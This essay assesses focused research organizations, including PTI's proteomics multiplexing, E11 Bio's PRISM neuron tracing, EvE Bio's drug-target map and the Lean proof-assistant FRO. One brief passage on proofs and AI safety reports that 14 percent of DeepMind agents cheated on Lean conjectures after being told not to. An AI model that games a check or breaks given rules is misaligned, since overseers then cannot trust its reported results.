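A rough calculation shows what an FRO has to achieve to justify its cost. Suppose 400 labs use its tool for ten years and each spends $1 million a year, for a total of $4 billion. If research output rises in proportion to spending, a $35 million tool pays for itself by making those labs just under 1 percent more productive. If the project had only a one-in-ten chance of working, a success would have to make them about 9 percent more productive. With 20 labs instead of 400, the gain would have to be 17.5 percent even if success were certain. The calculation already accounts for what small grants would have produced, because it compares the tool with what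 the same money would buy in ordinary research.

The number of users therefore matters a great deal, and it is much easier to measure than productivity. Faherty (2026), in *New Science’s Report on the NSF*, argues that nobody can properly judge most proposals for reforming the agency, because science has no widely accepted and rigorous way to measure the quality of its output. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that the government should have several funding mechanisms because nobody knows which will prove important. That is a good argument for trying some FROs, but not for funding a hundred of them before anyone has checked how many scientists use what the first dozen built.

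## What the first organizations have produced

The first FROs announce their own papers, software and datasets, so their outputs are easy to list. Use by outsiders matters more but is harder to trace. The 2025 table of nine FROs by Marblestone and colleagues has a column for "contribution/proof of use," but only the Lean FRO's entry names outside users of its software. The other eight entries describe only what the organization itself built, released or achieved.

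Most claims about outputs also come from Convergent or the FROs. Some come with a preprint, a paper posted before a journal's reviewers have checked it. Parallel Squared Technology Institute, E11 Bio and EvE Bio have published enough detail for an outsider to compare their targets with the evidence.

### Parallel Squared Technology Institute

Two cells from the same tissue can contain very different amounts of each protein, so biologists want to measure proteins one cell at a time. McCarty's *How to Scale Proteomics* puts the current cost at $2 to $50 per cell. Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI), which started in 2023, aims to cut that cost 100-fold, to between 2 and 50 cents. McCarty visited its laboratory in Massachusetts in 2025 and explains its methods well, but Convergent paid for his reporting, so his article isn't an independent assessment.

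The standard instrument is the mass spectrometer, which separates protein fragments by mass and electric charge. A batch can take 30 to 60 minutes to pass through, and scientists have usually had to wait for it to finish before loading the next. PTI combines two methods to fit 27 samples into each run. Its chemists attach a tag of a different mass to the proteins of each of nine cells, so the same fragment produces nine separate signals. The team also loads three of these nine-cell batches a few minutes apart, a method it calls timePlex. Software then matches each signal to its cell using the loading times, masses and tags.

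In *Increasing mass spectrometry throughput using time-encoded sample multiplexing*, PTI's preprint on timePlex, Derks, McDonnell and colleagues tested two versions. One used three tags and three batches, for nine samples per run. The other used nine tags and three batches, for 27 samples per run and more than 500 a day. They report that timePlex also works on single cells. They expect the combined method to eventually exceed 1,000 samples a day, but they haven't shown that yet.

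The gain is 27-fold compared with a machine that analyzes one sample at a time. *Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* (2022), a peer-reviewed paper from the university laboratory where PTI's founders had worked, had already reported a three-tag method, and the gain over that method is ninefold. McCarty estimates that a scientist working around the clock with existing methods might analyze 100 cells a day, so 500 a day is a fivefold gain.

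Across all of proteomics, 27 samples per run is not a record, because a different kind of tag can already label more. *UltraPlex-TMT* describes sets of these tags that label up to 35 samples for a single run. The tags all have the same total mass, and the instrument tells them apart only after breaking them, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Marblestone, of Convergent, and colleagues credit PTI with a more than 27-fold gain in multiplexing, the number of samples analyzed together. Marblestone also told FAS that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics by 27 times. The preprint supports the multiplexing claim, though its figure is exactly 27. Its abstract reports samples per run and samples per day but no costs.

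A 27-fold gain in samples per run would cut costs by much less than 27-fold unless the other steps also became cheaper. Suppose instrument time makes up 80 percent of the cost of analyzing a cell and preparation makes up the rest. Sharing the instrument time among 27 cells would cut the total cost per cell by a factor of about 4.4. Even if instrument time were free, the total would fall only fivefold. The real shares may be different, but PTI can't reach its hundredfold target unless preparation gets much cheaper. McCarty expects preparation to become the main bottleneck as the tags improve, because the robot that isolates neurons from brain tissue will no longer keep up.

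PTI is still working on the tags. Specht, Yeh and colleagues describe some of the chemistry in *PSMtags improve peptide sequencing and throughput in sensitive proteomics*, and McCarty reports that the team had screened 10,000 candidates by August 2025 and hoped to make hundreds of thousands. PTI is also using its methods to compare neurons from people who died at different stages of Alzheimer's disease. This is a serious application, but it is the developer's own. Marblestone and colleagues mention collaborations with academics and contract research companies but don't name a laboratory that has adopted the method for its own work.

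### E11 Bio

E11 Bio hopes to map brain wiring for a hundredth of what the established method costs. In that method, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices and image them with an electron microscope, then software traces each neuron from slice to slice. People have to correct the software's many mistakes. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent dataset of about a cubic millimeter in which roughly 1,500 cells needed more than a million human corrections, or over 650 per cell.

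E11's method, PRISM, gives each neuron a molecular label that software can recognize anywhere along the neuron. The researchers made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different chemical tag, and used viruses to carry them into a mouse's hippocampus. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the tagged proteins. Since each tag can be present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations.

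The team then embeds a slice of the brain in a gel and expands it to five times its original width, so that a light microscope can resolve details otherwise too small to see. A microscope can distinguish only a few colors at once, so the team stains and images the slice in several rounds to record all 18 tags and five markers for synapses, the connections between neurons.

A machine-learning program traces the neurons using both their shape and their labels. If a fiber disappears at a damaged spot and two similar fibers emerge on the other side, the program can choose the one with matching labels. Park and colleagues compare this to reading the London Underground map in color instead of black and white.

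In their test, the expected distance the software could trace without an error was eight times as long as with a single color. The labels also let it reconnect fibers across gaps of hundreds of microns, which is useful because researchers often lose slices. The team also used the tool to find that certain large synaptic structures tend to match the size of their neighbors on the same branch of a neuron.

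These results are good for a first version, but the task was easier than mapping a brain. The eightfold gain is over single-color light microscopy, not electron microscopy. Only some of the neurons were labeled, whereas a complete wiring map must distinguish all the tightly packed neurons. The imaged volume was about 10 million cubic microns, or a hundredth of a cubic millimeter, and a whole mouse brain is roughly 50,000 times larger. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a pilot study.

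The hundredfold figure is a forecast from *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), which starts from estimates in a Wellcome Trust report on mapping one mouse brain by electron microscopy. Imaging would cost about $300 million, aligning the images and tracing the neurons another $800 million, and proofreading (human correction of the tracing) between $7 billion and $21 billion. At the high estimate, the total is about $22 billion, 95 percent of it for proofreading.

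A hundredfold cut would reduce that total to about $220 million. Payne expects imaging to become ten times cheaper and tracing at least ten times cheaper. If both costs fall tenfold, they will total $110 million, leaving about $110 million for proofreading. Proofreading would then have to become about 190 times cheaper.

If human corrections instead fall in proportion to the eightfold gain in tracing distance, proofreading would still cost about $2.6 billion, and the total would be about $2.7 billion, an eightfold saving. The saving could be larger, because the labels also help software repair gaps that people now repair by hand, or much smaller in densely labeled tissue. PRISM has removed one obstacle to cheap brain maps, but E11 is still far from demonstrating a hundredfold cost cut.

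Payne planned to increase both the volume imaged and the variety of labels about tenfold each year, and predicted that a map of an entire mouse brain could be possible within five years of December 2024. Five tenfold increases from a hundredth of a cubic millimeter would exceed the volume of a mouse brain. But each increase is a large engineering project, and E11 posted its first release late, in September 2025, after promising the preprint for early that year.

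Outsiders can already try parts of PRISM. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* offers the software, images and training data. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA to laboratories, lists the DNA needed to make the labels in its *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*. Addgene's order records could show how many groups have requested the DNA. Availability doesn't show that anyone outside E11 and its collaborators has traced a neuron with PRISM.

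### EvE Bio

Most drugs act on proteins other than the one they were designed for. These unintended targets cause some side effects and occasionally reveal a new use for an old drug. According to Convergent Research's *EvE Bio*, the organization of that name began in 2023 with a five-year mission to identify all the unintended targets of small-molecule drugs, which chemists can usually make into pills.

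EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* describes a library of 1,397 compounds, mostly drugs approved in the United States. EvE tests them against three classes of human protein: nuclear receptors, which switch genes on and off; G-protein-coupled receptors, which sit in the cell membrane and respond to signals from outside the cell; and protein kinases, which activate or deactivate other proteins. The tests measure what a compound does to its target, such as activating or blocking it, and not just whether it binds. EvE also tests whether each compound harms cells. It adds results for new targets every other month.

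EvE Bio reports every drug-protein combination it tests, including those in which it found no interaction, which may be the dataset's best feature. Researchers tend to publish the interactions they find, so when a pair is missing from the literature, a reader can't tell whether anyone tested it. A machine-learning model needs examples of pairs that interact and pairs that don't. EvE Bio also ran all the tests by consistent methods, which helps because results from different laboratories are often hard to combine.

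Outside descriptions give a rough idea of the dataset's size. Owl Posting's *Mapping the off-target effects of every FDA-approved drug in existence (EvE Bio)*, an enthusiastic essay written with help from EvE's chief executive, gives a figure of about 1,600 drugs, somewhat more than EvE's own. A passage quoted in the forum thread *Mapping off-target effects of small molecule drugs* gives counts of 56 GPCRs and 29 nuclear receptors. Multiplying these 85 targets by EvE's own count of compounds gives about 119,000 drug-target pairs, excluding any kinases.

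By that count, EvE had covered more than half of the 48 human nuclear receptors but a small share of the several hundred GPCRs. Its mission to find all unintended targets extends much further, since drugs also act on ion channels, transporters and many enzymes outside the three classes. EvE calls its dataset the largest public one of its kind, which could well be true even though the map is far from complete.

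EvE Bio has some evidence of demand. Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps* describes its collaboration with DrugBank, which runs a database of drugs, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. EvE Bio also names DrugBank as its commercial sponsor, so DrugBank presumably sees some value in the dataset. But neither partnership shows that researchers use the data, and the forum passage mentions only interest from machine-learning companies. Better evidence would be a drug-discovery team that used the data to make a decision, or a model that predicted the results of new experiments more accurately after training on it.

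EvE could easily provide some of this evidence. Anyone who wants the files must accept its terms and share contact details, so EvE could publish how many organizations have requested them and how many came back for later releases.

### The other early organizations

Convergent describes the remaining FROs much more briefly. The table below combines what Marblestone and colleagues wrote with what Marblestone told FAS, so all of it is self-reported.

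| Organization | Target | Reported output | Outside involvement named by Convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| [C]Worthy | Measure ocean carbon removal easily and accurately | Modeling software and a global atlas | CarbonPlan packages and distributes its models |
| Cultivarium | Make it possible to grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes, a tool for recording lab techniques, and automated experiments on DNA delivery | None |
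| Forest Neurotech (now Arbor Neuroscience) | Image and alter human brain activity with ultrasound | First images of human brain activity made with an ultrasound chip | Butterfly Network supplied chip technology |
| Imprint | Trace past chronic disease through immune memory cells | A statistical model of how B cells, which make antibodies, develop | None |
| Dragonfly | Make the first map of faint atomic matter and dark matter | First light from a prototype telescope | None |

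[C]Worthy's atlas is the closest of these to a finished public good. Adding alkaline material to the sea is one proposed way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, because it lets the water absorb more of the gas. The amount absorbed depends on where the material is added, since currents can carry the treated water away from the surface before it has absorbed all it could. A company that sells carbon removal needs an estimate of this amount, and a buyer has good reason to want an independent one. The atlas could serve both. CarbonPlan distributes it, but that doesn't show whether buyers or regulators rely on it.

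Cultivarium's tools would be useful to scientists who study neglected species if the predicted recipes work. A good measure of their usefulness would be the number of previously uncultured microbes that other laboratories have grown with them, but Convergent's summary doesn't include that number.

Forest Neurotech's result is an important technical step, since a chip could make ultrasound imaging of the brain smaller and cheaper. The organization set out to both read and change brain activity, but the reported result covers only reading. Marblestone told FAS that FROs had put neural devices into human studies "with unprecedented speed and safety." This claim is hard to assess without knowing how long comparable devices took to reach human studies and what their complication rates were.

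Imprint and Dragonfly are further from their targets. A better model of B-cell development may help researchers reconstruct how a person's immune cells are related, but Imprint's goal is to use those cells to find out which diseases the person has had. Dragonfly's prototype telescope has recorded its first image, a milestone called first light, but the organization has yet to produce its map.

There is little to assess yet for CHI-FRO, Meridial or Echo Labs.

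### Missed targets and closures

All nine organizations in the 2025 table were still on the list Convergent Research published in April 2026, so probably none had closed early. The list gives each organization's purpose but not its milestones, so it doesn't show whether they are on schedule.

E11's preprint clearly missed its date, though a delay of some months is minor for a project of this kind. The hundredfold cost cut is more important. Payne's 2024 forecast puts it at the end of 2029, about eight years after E11 started in 2021 and longer than an FRO is supposed to last. E11 may hand the work to someone else before then, and without its original milestones, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2029 date counts as a delay. Schmidt Futures announced E11 as an effort to develop tools for understanding how the brain is wired, and Cultivarium as one to make diverse microorganisms accessible.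 Both statements are too vague to show whether either organization has failed.

The lack of closures is a little surprising. Marblestone told FAS that people would typically call FROs "high risk, high reward" projects. If each of the nine had even a 20 percent chance of failing by now, and the chances were independent, the probability of no failures would be about 13 percent, which isn't low enough to prove anything. Several are also too young to have failed visibly, and a team can change its approach when the first one doesn't work. But the targets could also be so loose that nearly any outcome short of closure would meet them. Publishing each FRO's original milestones next to its results would answer much of this question.

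### What the results can show without a comparison group

Rodriques told FAS that the FRO model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments." The results show that FROs can recruit teams, build complicated tools and release them. Because none of the experiments has a control group, the results don't establish whether FROs do this faster or more cheaply than the same people would have elsewhere.

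PTI is a good example of the difficulty. Its founders came from a university laboratory that had already published the three-tag method, so they would probably have made further progress without an FRO. Another group developed a method much like timePlex. *SynchroSep-MS* describes sending two samples through separate columns into one mass spectrometer, with a fixed delay between them, and reports that this nearly doubled the information from a single run. PTI's method handles 27 samples, however, and its large tag-screening program would have been hard to run as a student's thesis. So the FRO probably affected the scale of the result more than the basic idea.

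The idea behind PRISM is also older than E11's preprint. *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy* (2017) simulated how molecular barcodes and expanded tissue might help software trace neurons. It warned that nobody had shown that barcodes could fill an entire neuron, including its finest parts. E11's protein labels address that problem, which is the kind of engineering an FRO is meant to do. But Park and colleagues include researchers from MIT, Harvard, the Francis Crick Institute and other established institutions, and they cite other groups that have reconstructed neurons with light microscopes. It's hard to say how much of the result those laboratories would have reached by themselves.

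EvE Bio has the strongest claim to have produced something nobody else would have. Its tests use familiar methods, so other organizations could have run them years earlier, but evidently none did at this scale. A plausible reason, given in the forum passage, is that the benefit was too vague for companies and the cost too high for academics. But a contract research firm could probably have run the tests too, so EvE is better evidence that the dataset needed charitable money than that it needed an FRO.

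The FRO model is harder to judge by its results because Convergent chooses capable founders and problems that look solvable, which would improve results under almost any arrangement. Five teams developed plans in the UK residency and only two became FROs, so someone could make a small comparison by following what the other three build. But if the funders chose the best two teams, those should do better even if the FRO model adds nothing.

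Convergent's Gap Map of April 2025 could support a larger test. In 2030, independent reviewers could check which gaps had closed, who had closed them and how many laboratories were using the results. If universities and companies had filled most of the suitable gaps, FROs would look much less necessary. The case for FROs would be much stronger if those gaps had closed only where an FRO had worked, although Convergent may have picked the easier ones.

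## The Lean proof assistant as a test case

The Lean FRO has much better evidence of outside use than any other FRO. Mathematicians, software engineers and several of the largest AI companies use Lean, the proof assistant it develops. But Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, so many of them might have used it without the FRO.

### What Lean checks

The Lean FRO's website includes a short proof that the factorial of a whole number is always positive. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by definition.) With the notation spelled out, it takes two lines:

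```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line names the theorem and states that the factorial of n is greater than 0 for every n. Everything after "by" is the proof. The command "intro n" picks an arbitrary number, and "induction n" splits the claim into two cases: the factorial of 0 is positive, and if the factorial of n is positive, so is the factorial of n + 1. "Grind" is an automated tool that searches for a proof of each case. The first case holds because the factorial of 0 is 1. The second holds because the factorial of n + 1 is n + 1 times the factorial of n, and the product of two positive numbers is positive.

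Users don't have to trust grind, because it must produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel is about 8,000 lines of code (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). In principle, a mistake anywhere else in Lean can't let a false proof through.

Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard writes a Lean version that fails to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse,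 because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

### Lean before the FRO

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research, where people used proof assistants to show that software had no bugs. Mathematicians adopted it and in 2017 started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so that new projects don't have to start from the axioms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that in 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged the community to check a theorem of his that he wasn't entirely sure of, and that they succeeded. Mathlib had more than 10,000 contributions by August 2021, according to the Lean FRO's timeline.

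De Moura had meanwhile started a new version, Lean 4. The community finished moving Mathlib to it in July 2023, the month the FRO opened, so the FRO started with a library that already worked on Lean 4.

The Sloan Foundation (2023), which gave the FRO just under $2 million, described Lean as the clear frontrunner among open-source proof assistants. It also thought that Lean needed much more work on automation, scale and ease of use, and that academic incentives were poorly suited to this work. Sloan was explaining its own grant, but its description fits the case for FROs well, because mathematicians don't get papers out of work like fixing a slow build system.

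### What the FRO has added

De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO with a five-year mission to improve Lean's scale, usability and proof automation. It hired 11 people in its first year, and its slides from 2025 show a team of 22.

The FRO doesn't appear to publish a total budget. Besides Sloan's grant, it received half of a $10 million gift from the financier Alex Gerko in July 2025, and the other half went to a separate Mathlib Initiative. Amazon and the AI startup Harmonic donated in 2026, and the FRO calls Amazon's gift the largest in its history. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, which is only a guess, a team of 22 would cost $5.5 million a year, or about $27 million over five years, which is near the low end for an FRO.

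In its first annual review, the Lean FRO reported closing 406 issues and making more than 900 improvements. Monthly users rose 49 percent and the number of courses using Lean rose 89 percent. The review also reported that Mathlib had efficiency problems, new users waited too long for help, and the reference manual was unfinished. The FRO had chosen five measures of its progress, but it couldn't calculate one reliably and was reworking another.

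The manual now exists, and the FRO made 12 releases in 2025. De Moura reports that opening all of Mathlib takes 3 gigabytes of memory, down from 6. Six releases each reduced the computation needed to build Mathlib by between 2.2 and 9.7 percent, for a total reduction of about a fifth. More than a third of that reduction came from one change by Jovan Gerbscheid, an outside contributor. The FRO also built grind, which shipped in August 2025, and by January 2026 Mathlib used it more than 2,800 times.

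Other work is late. In its plan for the year to July 2026, the Lean FRO promised a release candidate for a stable standard library, an automatic code formatter, and a code generator that uses memory more efficiently. In its next plan, the formatter is still to come, the library is only approaching stability, and work on the memory feature will start in 2027. A promise like this can discourage other people's work even before the deadline. When the FRO announced the formatter, Rothgang (2025), in *Discussion*, asked whether the community's own work on formatting was now a waste of time.

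### What Lean contributed to the AI results

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. One of them, AlphaProof, worked in Lean and used Mathlib. Lean is valuable to such a system because it can grade proofs automatically. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the difficulty of training AI on long proofs without it: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

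Marblestone and colleagues say the Lean FRO helped DeepMind win that medal and "enabled" Harmonic's Aristotle to reach gold level in 2025. Aristotle did use Lean, but AI companies had other ways to reach that level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI reached a gold-level score the same month as Aristotle with proofs in ordinary language, which three former medalists graded.

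In 2026 Lean became more important for checking results than for finding them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, its agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and another model spent 17 more hours putting it into Lean and checking it. Mathematicians still dispute whether the proof answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, and Lean can't settle that dispute.

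On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Buzzard estimates that around 45 percent include some Lean code. For about 38 (13 percent) of the 290 theorems that came with code, he found that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining code would fail his tests, and warns only that nobody had run them systematically.

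OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in Lean's favor, because a single error accounted for all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

Lean was essential to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof, and the Lean FRO endorsed the statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million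 for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. The institute's rules require publication and a two-year wait.

### How much credit the FRO deserves

Lean already led other proof assistants when the FRO started in 2023, so its lead isn't evidence that the FRO helped. Its community was already growing too. Lean's online forum took 45 months to reach 5,000 members, in November 2021, and another 34 to reach 10,000. More than half of those 34 months passed before the FRO existed. The Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations by June 2026, but much of that growth coincided with the rush of AI companies into mathematics.

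The FRO deserves much of the credit for the later results if Lean could not have supported them well without a full-time team, nobody else would have paid for that team in time, and the AI companies had no good substitute for Lean.

Without the FRO, Lean probably would have struggled with very large proofs. In June 2024, Mathlib had 1.56 million lines, and the Lean FRO was already planning for 10 million. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has over 13 million. Halving memory use matters at that size, but a rich company can also make up for a slow tool by buying more powerful computers. When Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

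The FRO's claim is weakest on funding. A few users with enough at stake can find it worthwhile to pay for a public good themselves, despite the usual argument that companies won't pay for an open tool because they can't recover its value. Microsoft employed de Moura when he created Lean, and Amazon employs him now while he leads the FRO's technical work. Axiom, a startup that builds on Lean, raised $200 million in 2026, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

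The timing supports the case for the FRO. De Moura told Superinteressante that even in 2023 nobody imagined the AI uses of Lean, and the gifts from Harmonic and Amazon came only in 2026. If companies would have waited that long to fund Lean, the FRO supplied more than two years of engineering that nobody else would have paid for. But de Moura's recollection can't be quite right, because DeepMind had its silver medal within a year of the FRO's founding, so at least one wealthy company must have seen the potential early.

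AI companies could have moved to another proof assistant. In 2024, losing Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, would have set them back badly. By 2026 they might have been able to replace it, since Axiom's agents turned about 7,650 pages of algebraic geometry into 16 million lines of Lean, and similar agents could perhaps have built a comparable library for the other proof assistant.

The best evidence for the FRO comes from its work on trust. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have "proved" any theorem. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.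 In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof look checked.

The FRO responded by adding more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the FRO. A second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language. The FRO released both in October, five weeks before they were needed to check the Riemann proof.

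| What the Riemann check used | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement of the hypothesis | Mathlib's contributors |
| The official kernel | De Moura, before the FRO; the FRO maintains it |
| Comparator, which confirms that a proof matches the intended statement | The FRO |
| Con-leche and con-ron | The FRO, with Claude |
| Nanoda, an independent checker | An outside developer |
| Repeated builds of the whole proof | Dozens of people, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT |

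Without the FRO, mathematicians would still have had the statement, the kernel and nanoda, so they could have checked the proof, but they would have had less reason to trust the result. Outsiders had been finding kernel bugs for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to write and verify a checker in Lean itself, had already exposed one. No AI company owns the checker, which also helps, because mathematicians might have been slower to accept a proof from Anthropic if Anthropic had also controlled the software used to check it.

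The FRO probably deserves a good deal of credit for making Lean dependable at its present size, but little for AI companies' decision to use it. It is the clearest success among FROs, but an unusual one. It took over a popular tool with a large volunteer community, so an FRO that has to find its first user can't expect the same result.

### Proofs about software

Lean can also prove that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. De Moura says this once cost ten times as much as writing the program, so only critical code such as cryptography justified the expense. Amazon has used Lean to verify its Cedar software, and Microsoft has used it on production cryptography. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, and it also creates a need for them. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura discusses what it would take to trust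 AI-written code and autonomous agents.

Proofs matter to AI safety because they let people use an AI system's work without trusting the system. That is useful because AI agents can break rules they have been given. The Next Web reported that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14 percent cheated after being told not to.

A proof covers only what someone has specified. kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing still found two bugs. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, which can make a program stop responding, because no specification ruled it out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

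In its 2024 roadmap, the Lean FRO suggested that developers could prove properties of the AI models themselves, "ensuring robustness and reliability." This claim is too strong. A developer might prove that a small network's output always stays within a stated range, but they would have to define "reliable" formally in Lean before they could prove that a model is reliable.

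## Milestones, staff and fixed end dates

The Lean FRO publishes a plan every year, so outsiders can see that its code formatter is late. The inventors of the focused research organization (FRO) proposed a stricter arrangement, in which donors would pay for about five years in advance, the team would commit to numerical milestones before it began, and the organization would close or turn into something else at the end. Convergent Research has since loosened most of these terms. It still wants each FRO's final aim to stay fixed, but at least one FRO seems to have changed its aim.

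### Targets that move

Convergent modeled the milestones in many early FRO proposals on those of DARPA, which writes intermediate and final targets into its contracts. Suppose a team of chemists promises to make a technique a hundred times cheaper in five years. A contract that assumed steady progress might require the cost to fall by a factor of about 2.5 every year, making the technique 2.5, 6.3, 16, 40 and finally 100 times cheaper than at the start. Real projects seldom progress so evenly. The chemists may need three years to get a new label to work, during which the cost doesn't fall at all, and then achieve most of the saving at once. A manager who enforced the contract would cancel this project early. The team could avoid cancellation by making small savings in the old technique, but that would only delay work on the new label.

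After four years of running FROs, Marblestone and colleagues concluded that "science doesn't run on a clock." They had found it hard to forecast the right milestones years ahead, and they thought people learned most from things that failed. They also couldn't simply copy the way startups measure progress, because a team can't use revenue, user numbers or its next funding round to judge whether its microscope is good enough.

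By 2025, Convergent was advising FROs to plan at several levels. The final aim, or "North Star," stays the same. Intermediate goals are specific but can change as the team learns. The team revises its near-term plan several times a year, and go/no-go points are used to check whether the premise is sound enough for the project to continue.

For a brain-mapping project like E11 Bio's, a sensible go/no-go test would be whether the protein labels reach the thinnest branches of a neuron. If they didn't, better microscopes and software could not rescue the method. (This example is hypothetical.)

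Such tests could save a lot of money. Suppose a donor funds ten five-year FROs at $7 million a year each, and four are going to fail. If tests at the end of the second year identify two of the four and the donor stops funding them, the donor saves three years of spending on each, or $42 million in total. That is enough to fund another FRO for five years, with $7 million left over.

### Whether failure stays visible

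The danger of adaptive goals is that a team can miss one, say it has learned something, and set an easier one. The explanation will often be true, so an outsider can't easily tell a team that changed its approach for a good reason from one that is slowly lowering its ambitions, especially if the team keeps only the latest version of its plan.

The fixed final aim doesn't help much with this, because nobody can test it until near the end. During the middle years, discipline has to come from the go/no-go points, and somebody has to enforce them. The team has an obvious reason not to, since its members would lose their jobs if the project stopped. Donors are more detached but may have little leverage left, because Convergent tries to secure as much of each budget as possible at the start. It does this because a fast-moving organization has trouble raising money midway. This gives the team stability,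 but a failing FRO may still have plenty of money.

Convergent is therefore the most likely to enforce milestones. It sits on the FROs' boards and understands the projects better than most donors do. But enforcing milestones can conflict with its other job of helping teams argue for a change of direction, and its reputation depends on its FROs doing well. Marblestone told FAS that FROs have to balance specificity and flexibility in both their internal milestones and the ones they show to funders, which implies that the two sets can differ.

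No FRO appears to have closed early, so there is no public example of a go/no-go point stopping one.

The Lean FRO changes its goals each year but leaves its old plans online, so anyone can compare what it promised with what it delivered. Other FROs could do the same with little effort. Until they do, the looser system is probably better than the old one for running projects, but it makes their results harder to judge.

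### Feedback from users and funders

Rodriques warned FAS that FRO founders often make the mistake of thinking their unusual funding lets them just do research, without worrying about publishing or raising money. He urges FROs to publish early and often, and to talk to funders even when they don't need anything, because both are ways to find out whether the work is any good.

His original design may have encouraged the mistake. A startup that needs new funding every 18 months has to keep showing its work to skeptical investors, and a professor has to keep publishing to win the next grant. Five years of funding up front removes both pressures, which is part of the attraction for founders, but it also means an FRO has to make a deliberate effort to show its work to outsiders.

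The timing of releases matters a great deal when an organization has an end date. E11 Bio started in 2021 and released PRISM, its brain-mapping method, in September 2025. On a five-year schedule, that would leave about a year to learn from users and fix what they complained about. EvE Bio adds drug-testing results every other month, but it can release each batch of data as it finishes, while a brain-mapping method is of little use until its chemistry, imaging and software all work together. Still, E11 could let a few outside laboratories try individual parts earlier and learn from their difficulties before the whole system is ready.

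### Hiring and management

Before the first FROs opened, people worried that good scientists would refuse to join them. The work offered neither the job security of a university nor the equity of a startup, and everyone had to give up some freedom to build a shared tool. Marblestone and colleagues report that this fear was mostly wrong. FRO recruits include former chairs of academic departments and co-founders of large corporate laboratories, and Nobel laureates have asked whether an FRO would suit their own projects. This is good evidence that the jobs appeal to some senior people, but it doesn't show how many others turned them down.

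Pay makes it harder for FROs to fill jobs that technology companies also hire for. *Research Hardware Engineer*, a job advertisement from Arbor Neuroscience, the FRO formerly called Forest Neurotech, offers $183,000 to $240,000 a year. Before benefits, the top of that range is more than two-thirds of the roughly $350,000 a year that a typical FRO has per employee. An FRO can afford a few salaries at this level, but it can't outbid a large technology company for a whole team, and as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer, so it has to rely on people who want to work on its problem.

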